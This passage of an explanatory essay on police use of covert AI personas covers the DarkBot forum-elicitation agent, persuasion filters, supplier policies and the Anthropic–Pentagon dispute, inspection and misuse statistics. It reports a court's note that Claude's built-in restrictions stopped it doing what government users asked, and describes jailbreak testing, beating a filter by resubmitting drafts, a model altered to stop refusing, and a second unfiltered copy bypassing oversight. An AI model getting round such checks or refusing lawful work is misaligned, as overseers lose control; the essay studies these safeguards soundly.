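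Police also need protection from false accusations. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) discusses an earlier scheme of commitments and proofs that was later found to let any subject falsely accuse the authority of misconduct. Tom would have an obvious motive to claim that Maya had urged him to set the fire. If the commissioner had saved the roots of the log every hour, the force could prove what Maya had written.

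### An agent that could only ask questions

Researchers have already tested several of these limits on a covert AI system. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) describes DarkBot, which poses as an ordinary member of hacking forums and asks other members about their techniques. The researchers, most of them at the Politecnico di Milano, built it because forum users have become more careful about what they post unprompted.

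DarkBot divides the work among eleven agents, each a language model with its own instructions. Some decide whether a discussion is about hacking. Another picks a subject, another drafts five questions, and a reviewer sends back any that sound AI-written or are not a single natural question. A small model then rewrites the question in forum slang, and a final filter checks it before it goes out. Because separate agents write and check the messages, a user who tricks a writing agent still has to get its message past the filter.

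DarkBot's rules resemble an elicitation-only clause. It may ask clarifying and exploratory questions but may not encourage or assist crime. It must avoid drugs, weapons, pornography, violence and personal medical or judicial information, and it posts only in public discussions. It stops replying if someone accuses it of being a bot or tries to trick it into ignoring its rules ("jailbreaking").

The team tested the topic limits on 470 texts from the dark web. Only five texts about weapons, pornography or violence got past the agents that choose discussions. The final filter blocked DarkBot's question about the pornographic text, and DarkBot's questions about the other four were only about computer security.

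The manipulation-detection agent caught 92.8% of 845 jailbreak prompts. When the researchers put such prompts into three complete conversations, DarkBot answered none of them. Tested on its own with 347 harmful questions, the final filter blocked 89.6% in plain English but 85.6% once the slang model had rewritten them. Some of the questions it missed were fairly harmless, such as how to tattoo oneself.

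Bossi and colleagues multiply 7.2% by 14.4% to estimate that both safeguards would fail together about 1% of the time. This is correct only if the two failures are independent. But both agents run on the same model, Qwen3-32B, so wording that makes one fail may well make the other fail too. The true rate could be several times higher.

DarkBot then held 104 live conversations and posted 213 messages in them. No moderator suspended it. Nobody openly accused it of being a bot, so these conversations did not test the rule about accusations. The researchers monitored the live experiments and never had to step in.

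In one experiment, the researchers posted 20 identical opening messages on two forums and let DarkBot join one copy of each. Over a week, the discussions it joined gained on average 3.85 more pieces of useful intelligence, such as the name of a tool, than those it did not join, although the paper's totals of 223 and 154 imply 3.45. The plausible range is 0.37 to 7.38, so the gain may have been tiny. Several users sent DarkBot private messages with contact details, and one would share his tools only in a private chat. DarkBot followed its rule and did not join them there. A detective would have wanted to accept the invitation, and a police version of DarkBot would face constant pressure to drop the rule.

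The question-only rule still allows persuasion. "Won't the others think you're a coward?" is a single natural question, and it could push Tom into setting the fire. The team tested for banned topics and jailbreaks, but not for whether a question influenced anyone. Limiting the form of a message makes persuasion more awkward, but ruling it out requires checking the content.

### Why a persuasion filter mostly raises false alarms

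A police force could have a second model check every draft for persuasion. In an invented example, the force's personas write a million messages in a year, of which 1,000 try to change someone's views. The filter catches 95% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Persuasive | Not persuasive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
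| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged messages are persuasive, or about one in twelve. The filter is good, but persuasive messages are so rare that the 1% of other messages it wrongly flags far outnumber them.

The filter is still useful to a force that has people review the messages it flags. At 20 seconds a message and £45 an hour, as before, checking them takes 61 hours and costs about £2,700, compared with £250,000 to read all one million messages. Automatic blocking works less well because it would stop more than ten harmless messages for every persuasive one, and suspects would wonder why Maya often didn't reply.

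The fewer persuasive messages a force sends, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If 100 of the million messages were persuasive, the same filter would flag 10,094, of which 95 would be real cases. A reviewer who finds one real case in a hundred alarms will soon start dismissing them without checking. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help more than raising recall, because about half of the alarms in the original example would then be real.

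The assumed 95% recall may be too high. DarkBot's filter caught a smaller share than that, and it screened for drugs and weapons, which are easier to recognise than persuasion. Two careful readers could disagree about whether Maya's third complaint about the quarry is part of her cover or an attempt to persuade. She could also discourage Tom through twenty remarks that would each pass the filter on their own, so it should check whole conversations as well as single messages.

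An operator can get around the filter by submitting many drafts and using one that passes. If a force generated 16 drafts of each persuasive message, as the Reddit researchers did for their replies, and each draft had an independent 5% chance of escaping the filter, the chance that at least one got through would be 56%. The gateway should therefore limit attempts and log rejected drafts, since 16 refusals in a row are better evidence of intent than any single message.

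### What suppliers forbid

A police force that rents its model must also accept the supplier's terms. OpenAI bans the use of its services to build AI personas for covert influence operations or to create fake social media profiles, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The site also quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's usage policy, recorded before a revision in November 2026, which prohibited rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views".

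Anthropic says its policy also limits police use of its AI for surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring but permits back-office and analytical work. Its guidance for AI agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, forbids monitoring people's online activities without notice or consent. The policy that took effect in September 2025 required public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Read literally, these rules would forbid Maya even with a judge's approval.

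Suppliers can enforce such terms because they see the traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted influence and surveillance operations between December 2025 and August 2026. This is the company's own account, and it covers only the activity the company recognised. Covert use can be hard to recognise, because a request to write as a 24-year-old student who dislikes quarries looks much like a request for help with a novel.

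A supplier can also change its terms without asking anyone. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's revised policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and states that its prohibitions do not categorically exclude any industry. American attorneys general loosened the FBI's guidelines in a similar way, although a company may also tighten its rules.

Governments have objected to suppliers setting limits at all. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reported that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's policy. The larger dispute began in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit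 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the company refused to drop these bans on 26 February. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Two federal courts then reached different conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but could not punish Anthropic by ordering other agencies and military contractors to cut ties with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). She called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law.

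*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They held that weighing the risks was a matter for the President and the Secretary of War. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

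Neither court ordered Anthropic to accept the government's terms, and the dispute was about the military, not the police. But under the appeals court's ruling, a supplier that refuses can lose the government's contractors as customers, as well as the government itself, which gives other companies a strong incentive to agree. The government's position is also reasonable in one respect, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a detective has as much reason as a soldier to distrust a tool that may refuse halfway through an operation. This supports putting the limits in a statute, where suppliers can neither set them nor bargain them away. In the meantime, a police force whose supplier refuses can buy from another.

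### A force that runs its own model

An agency can also do without a supplier by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers, where no company can see the traffic or close the account. Under spyware contracts, the maker could at least cut off a customer.

DarkBot ran on one server with a single graphics processor because the researchers wanted to avoid sending people's personal data to a commercial provider. For the agents that had to discuss attacks, they chose a version of Google's Gemma 3 that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests. Police have an even better reason to run such a system themselves, since they handle the chats of suspects and bystanders. Doing so protects Tom's privacy, but it also removes the supplier's control over what the police do to him.

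The gateway has the same weakness. A force that runs its own model can start a second copy that has an ordinary login and no filter, log or judge's signature. The commissioner's key locks Maya's account, but an officer can open another one in minutes. Some processors can certify to an outsider which program they are running, so the commissioner could withhold his key from an altered gateway. That would protect the approved system from tampering but would not affect the second copy.

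Built-in limits are still worth having, because much of the drift in past cases was not deliberate. Judge McCalla traced most of the breaches in Memphis to ignorance, and a gateway that rejected every account not listed in the authorisation would have stopped "Bob Smith" from befriending activists whether or not the sergeant knew the rules. An officer who wants to exceed the authorisation has to set up a second system, which is hard to explain later as a misunderstanding. Courts can further discourage this by refusing evidence that has no matching entry in the log, although this does not protect people whom the police never prosecute.

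*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national scheme that links AI agents to their owners without telling websites who the owners are. The Ministry of Public Security knows which person is behind a reference number, and the State Information Center knows which agents belong to that number. Neither can name an agent's owner alone, so an investigator has to compel both to identify the owner.

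He and colleagues acknowledge that this design has no technical control that refuses an improper request, and that a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. Each agency may log its own step, but combining the two logs into a complete record requires both halves of the secret. They cite Koops on function creep and expect that a power to trace people for serious crimes may spread to minor infractions and routine surveillance, a problem they say "cannot be solved at the protocol layer". They accept that a cryptographic lock with several key-holders would resist abuse better, but point out that in practice the state would appoint the key-holders.

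Maya's gateway would have the same problem if the commissioner answered to the minister who runs the police. Requiring two keys protects against a rogue detective, but much less against a government policy when the same government holds both. He and colleagues recommend an independent oversight body with real enforcement power, regular review with expiry dates, and published totals of how often the authorities use the power, even though they work for the company and state bodies behind the system and had every reason to present the split between the two agencies as sufficient.

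## How would misuse be discovered?

A gateway can block only the messages that pass through it, and a judge can refuse only the operations that police bring to her. Someone else has to discover any other misuse, and in the past that was usually an outsider. Burglars exposed COINTELPRO, friends discovered that Mark Kennedy was an undercover officer, and a journalist uncovered Overwatch.

### Three exposures

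On 8 March 1971, burglars took more than 1,000 documents from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. They chose the night of the Muhammad Ali–Joe Frazier boxing match, when most people, including the police, were listening to the radio. According to HeinOnline's *COINTELPRO* (2026), they mailed documents anonymously to newspapers, and the police never caught them. Seven weeks after the burglary, the FBI closed its COINTELPRO programmes, which had run for 15 years.

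Official checks were slow even then. The Church Committee noted that the Justice Department did not investigate until 1974, and that its investigators worked from summaries the FBI had written. The FBI's closing order still allowed agents to propose similar actions in individual cases. When the committee asked for a list of any such actions taken since, the FBI first reported none, then found two, and the committee discovered a third.

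British police sent the officer Mark Kennedy into protest groups in 2003 under the name Mark Stone. Independent commissioners were inspecting undercover work in those years, but his exposure began when his girlfriend found a passport in his real name in 2010. His friends confronted him that October.

Overwatch took less time to discover. A discussion at a public county meeting in Arizona prompted the first requests for records. On 10 July 2024 Koebler (2024), in *Massive Blue (Maricopa County Sheriff)*, asked for contracts, manuals and case reports. After many reminders, the sheriff's office replied that it had no such records, which may be true. Cochise County charged Koebler $41.50 for copies of its documents. 404 Media needed dozens of requests to report the story it published in April 2025.

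### What changes when software does the talking

A chatbot can't be exposed in some of the ways that undercover police officers have been. One officer's girlfriend found a passport in his real name. Another officer, Peter Francis, had a change of heart and told journalists that he had spied on anti-racist campaigners for the Special Demonstration Squad in the 1990s. People who talk to a persona only online may never learn that it was software, or who ran it. When Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum for four months, the moderators found out because the researchers told them.

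Covert AI gives people fewer reasons to suspect misuse, but it could leave far better evidence of it. After 1971 the FBI filed any COINTELPRO-type proposal under the individual case. The Church Committee could not establish how much of this activity had continued, because someone would have had to search more than 500,000 case files. An inspector with access to a chatbot's transcripts could find in minutes every conversation that mentions a demonstration, and an append-only log would show whether the police force had removed any.

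### Inspection

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is best placed to look for misuse without a tip-off. In 2024 his office carried out 393 inspections, 157 of them at police and other law enforcement agencies. It visited every undercover unit in the country, found good levels of compliance and made 17 recommendations. Each application to renew an undercover deployment requires an inspection, and these applications rose from about six a month in 2023 to more than ten in 2024. Meanwhile, the office's budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4%, to £15.31 million. The Commissioner warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

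IPCO's *Policy Documents* explain that the office wants to know about the intrusion AI may cause and whether it increases the number of people authorities can investigate. Inspectors now raise both points on their visits. These are the right questions for covert AI, but inspectors can ask them only about systems they have heard of.

In 2022 and 2023, officials at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government hired contractors to gather information about landlords who had not removed unsafe cladding. The contractors used intermediaries with a false cover story to question 17 people in the property business. Neither the intermediaries nor the people they questioned knew that the client was the government. The intermediaries were therefore covert human intelligence sources, but the ministry had no procedures for using such sources and no official with the power to authorise them.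 Someone inside the ministry raised concerns in July 2023, and the ministry reported itself that October. IPCO then had to learn much of what had happened from the contractors, because the ministry had received only a cleaned-up summary. A force that buys conversations as a service, as Pinal County seems to have done, could be in the same position.

IPCO uses the term "status drift" for a related mistake, in which officers fail to notice that a contact has become a covert source who needs an authorisation. The same could easily happen with a chatbot that began by answering questions and then started to ask them.

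Inspection also depends on honest answers. In July 2026, IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) announced that MI5 had given false evidence to two courts. MI5 had maintained that it never departed from its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are, but one of its people had broken that policy when talking to a BBC journalist. MI5 also wrongly assured the inspectors more than once that it had kept to the policy. A recording of a phone call, kept by the BBC, showed that this was false. The inspectors did find serious failings in how MI5 handled the agent in 2022, and made it change its procedures.

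Inspectors of covert AI should hold their own copy of the log and choose what to read. Suppose a police force's AI personas have 10,000 conversations in a year and an inspector reads 200 at random. If 100 of the 10,000 broke the rules, she has an 87% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only ten did, her chance is 18%, so she would also need to search the full log for words that may indicate misuse, such as "protest" or "vote".

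### Telling people afterwards

British law requires the Commissioner to tell someone about an authority's error only if it caused them significant harm or prejudice and telling them is in the public interest. In 2024 IPCO found no error that met this test. It investigated nine potentially serious cases in which police, trying to reach a person in crisis, had gone to the wrong address and decided that the people there had not suffered enough harm.

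Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure requires the authorities to inform the target of an undercover investigation, and anyone else whom it significantly affected, even if the operation was lawful. They may wait while notice would endanger the investigation, someone's safety or the officer's further use undercover, but a court must agree to any delay beyond twelve months. Once notified, people have two weeks to ask a court whether the operation was lawful. The Code defines an undercover investigator as a police officer, so Germany would have to amend it to include chatbots.

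Notifying people would be easier with software than with human officers. An officer may not know the surname of everyone he met, but the system has the account of everybody it wrote to and could send the notice there. Police might argue that disclosing one persona would expose all the others built on the same model, and so could postpone notices forever. The law should not accept this argument, because software can be given a new persona within days. Notices can also hurt the suspect. If all forty members of the quarry campaign learned that police had been looking for an arsonist among them, they would soon work out that the suspect was Tom, even if he had dropped the idea. Notices to bystanders should therefore leave out whom the police suspected and of what.

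People who face charges have a stronger right, because English prosecutors must give the defence any material that might reasonably help it, although a judge can let them withhold sensitive items. In a case that relied on Maya, this material ought to include her instructions and the drafts the gateway rejected. Defence lawyers have more reason than any inspector to read every line. As with entrapment, though, disclosure helps only when a case reaches court.

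### Registers, insiders and platforms

With a public register of police AI, councillors and journalists would at least know what to ask about. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but police systems go into a section the public can't see, and an undercover chatbot may not count as high-risk. A useful entry would name the supplier, the offences the system may be used against and the cost, none of which would help a suspect recognise a persona.

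Staff can already take concerns to IPCO. It oversees 600 authorities but received only three disclosures in 2024. It found one unsubstantiated and closed another for lack of information. The third, about the prison service, was still under investigation. Covert AI would probably reduce the number of disclosures, because fewer people would take part in each operation. Legal protection for disclosures should therefore extend to the supplier's engineers, who may see more of the conversations than any detective does.

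Platforms can notice what no inspector can, such as fifty apparently unrelated accounts that log in from the same computer. In 2022 Meta removed a network of fake accounts and linked it to people associated with the US military. But by the time Facebook told the Memphis police to stop using fake accounts in 2018, the lawsuit over the city's decree had already revealed their "Bob Smith" account. Platforms also miss a great deal. DarkBot, for example, ran undisturbed on the hacking forums.

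### What a remedy looks like

Kate Wilson's case shows what a person can obtain once she knows she was deceived. Kennedy deceived her into a relationship that lasted from November 2003 to February 2005, and they remained friends until his exposure. She sued in October 2011, according to *Landmark ‘Spycops’ Judgment Finds Multiple Human Rights Violations By The Police*, published by her solicitors, Hodge Jones & Allen. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled on 30 September 2021, almost 18 years after the relationship began. Bruce, Versteeg and colleagues report that Wilson, who has no criminal convictions, discovered that at least five other undercover officers had watched her over more than ten years. The police admitted "very significant" breaches before the hearing but still disputed how serious they were.

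The order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Kate Wilson v Commissioner Of Police Of The Metropolis* (2022) declares that the police violated five of Wilson's rights under the European Convention, including the right not to suffer inhuman and degrading treatment. It also declares that Kennedy "directly influenced the Claimant's political opinions and her movements", in breach of her freedom of assembly and association. This matters for covert AI because a court can condemn secret persuasion as well as secret watching. The tribunal found that the 2000 Act was adequate but that the police had not complied with it.

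The tribunal awarded her £229,471.96, slightly more than the settlement, which included £87,809.45 for legal costs and £35,000 for non-financial harm. A separate civil claim had already compensated her for what Kennedy himself did.

The tribunal in Wilson's case had to consider at length what Kennedy's managers knew, and concluded that senior officers had known of the relationship, chosen not to know, or been negligent. Someone in Tom's position could hope for a quicker hearing, because the chatbot's log would record who changed Maya's instructions and when. But Tom, unlike Wilson, has no circle of friends who could find out that Maya does not exist.

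### Numbers that would show drift early

Regular statistics could point to misuse even if nobody suspected a particular operation. IPCO's statistics on communications data, the records of who contacted whom and when, are a useful model because they break down authorisations by type of crime. Public order offences made up 2,757 of 351,211 entries in 2024, or less than 1%, and their share has fallen slightly since 2020, so these figures show no sign of drift towards protest. However, the "Other" category had 21,075 entries, enough to hide a good deal of drift. For undercover officers, IPCO publishes the number of authorisations, renewals and refusals, but not which crimes they concerned.

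For covert AI, it would also help to know how many people the system talked to, how many of them were not suspects, and how many the police charged. The table below gives invented figures for a police force licensed to use covert AI against child abuse, fraud and arson.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations against child abuse | 30 | 32 | 33 |
| Operations against fraud | 8 | 14 | 20 |
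| Operations against arson | 2 | 14 | 37 |
| People the system talked to | 2,000 | 4,500 | 12,000 |
| Of these, not suspects | 200 (10%) | 1,350 (30%) | 7,200 (60%) |
| People charged | 240 (12%) | 315 (7%) | 360 (3%) |

The force could truthfully announce that charges had risen by half in two years. But most of its conversations are now with people it does not suspect of anything, and the growth is in arson, the one offence on the list that could be a reason to watch campaigners like Tom.

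The table doesn't prove misuse. A real wave of arson attacks would also increase the number of operations. Fraud cases can take years to reach a charge, so the statistics should record each charge under the year its operation began. In child abuse cases, finding a victim may matter more than charging anyone. But a rule could still require the Commissioner to read the transcripts of any category in which non-suspects exceed, say, a quarter of the people contacted. Under that rule, he would have been reading the arson transcripts after the second year. The Special Demonstration Squad might not have lasted as long if the Home Office had had to publish each year how few of its reports concerned public order.

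A force that knows about the rule will be tempted to call everybody a suspect. The count should include as suspects only people whom the judge's approval names, or who approached the persona first in a place the approval covers. Small forces should report jointly, so that the table does not reveal a single operation in one town. None of these figures would include a persona that an officer runs from his own laptop, which the platforms are still the most likely to notice.
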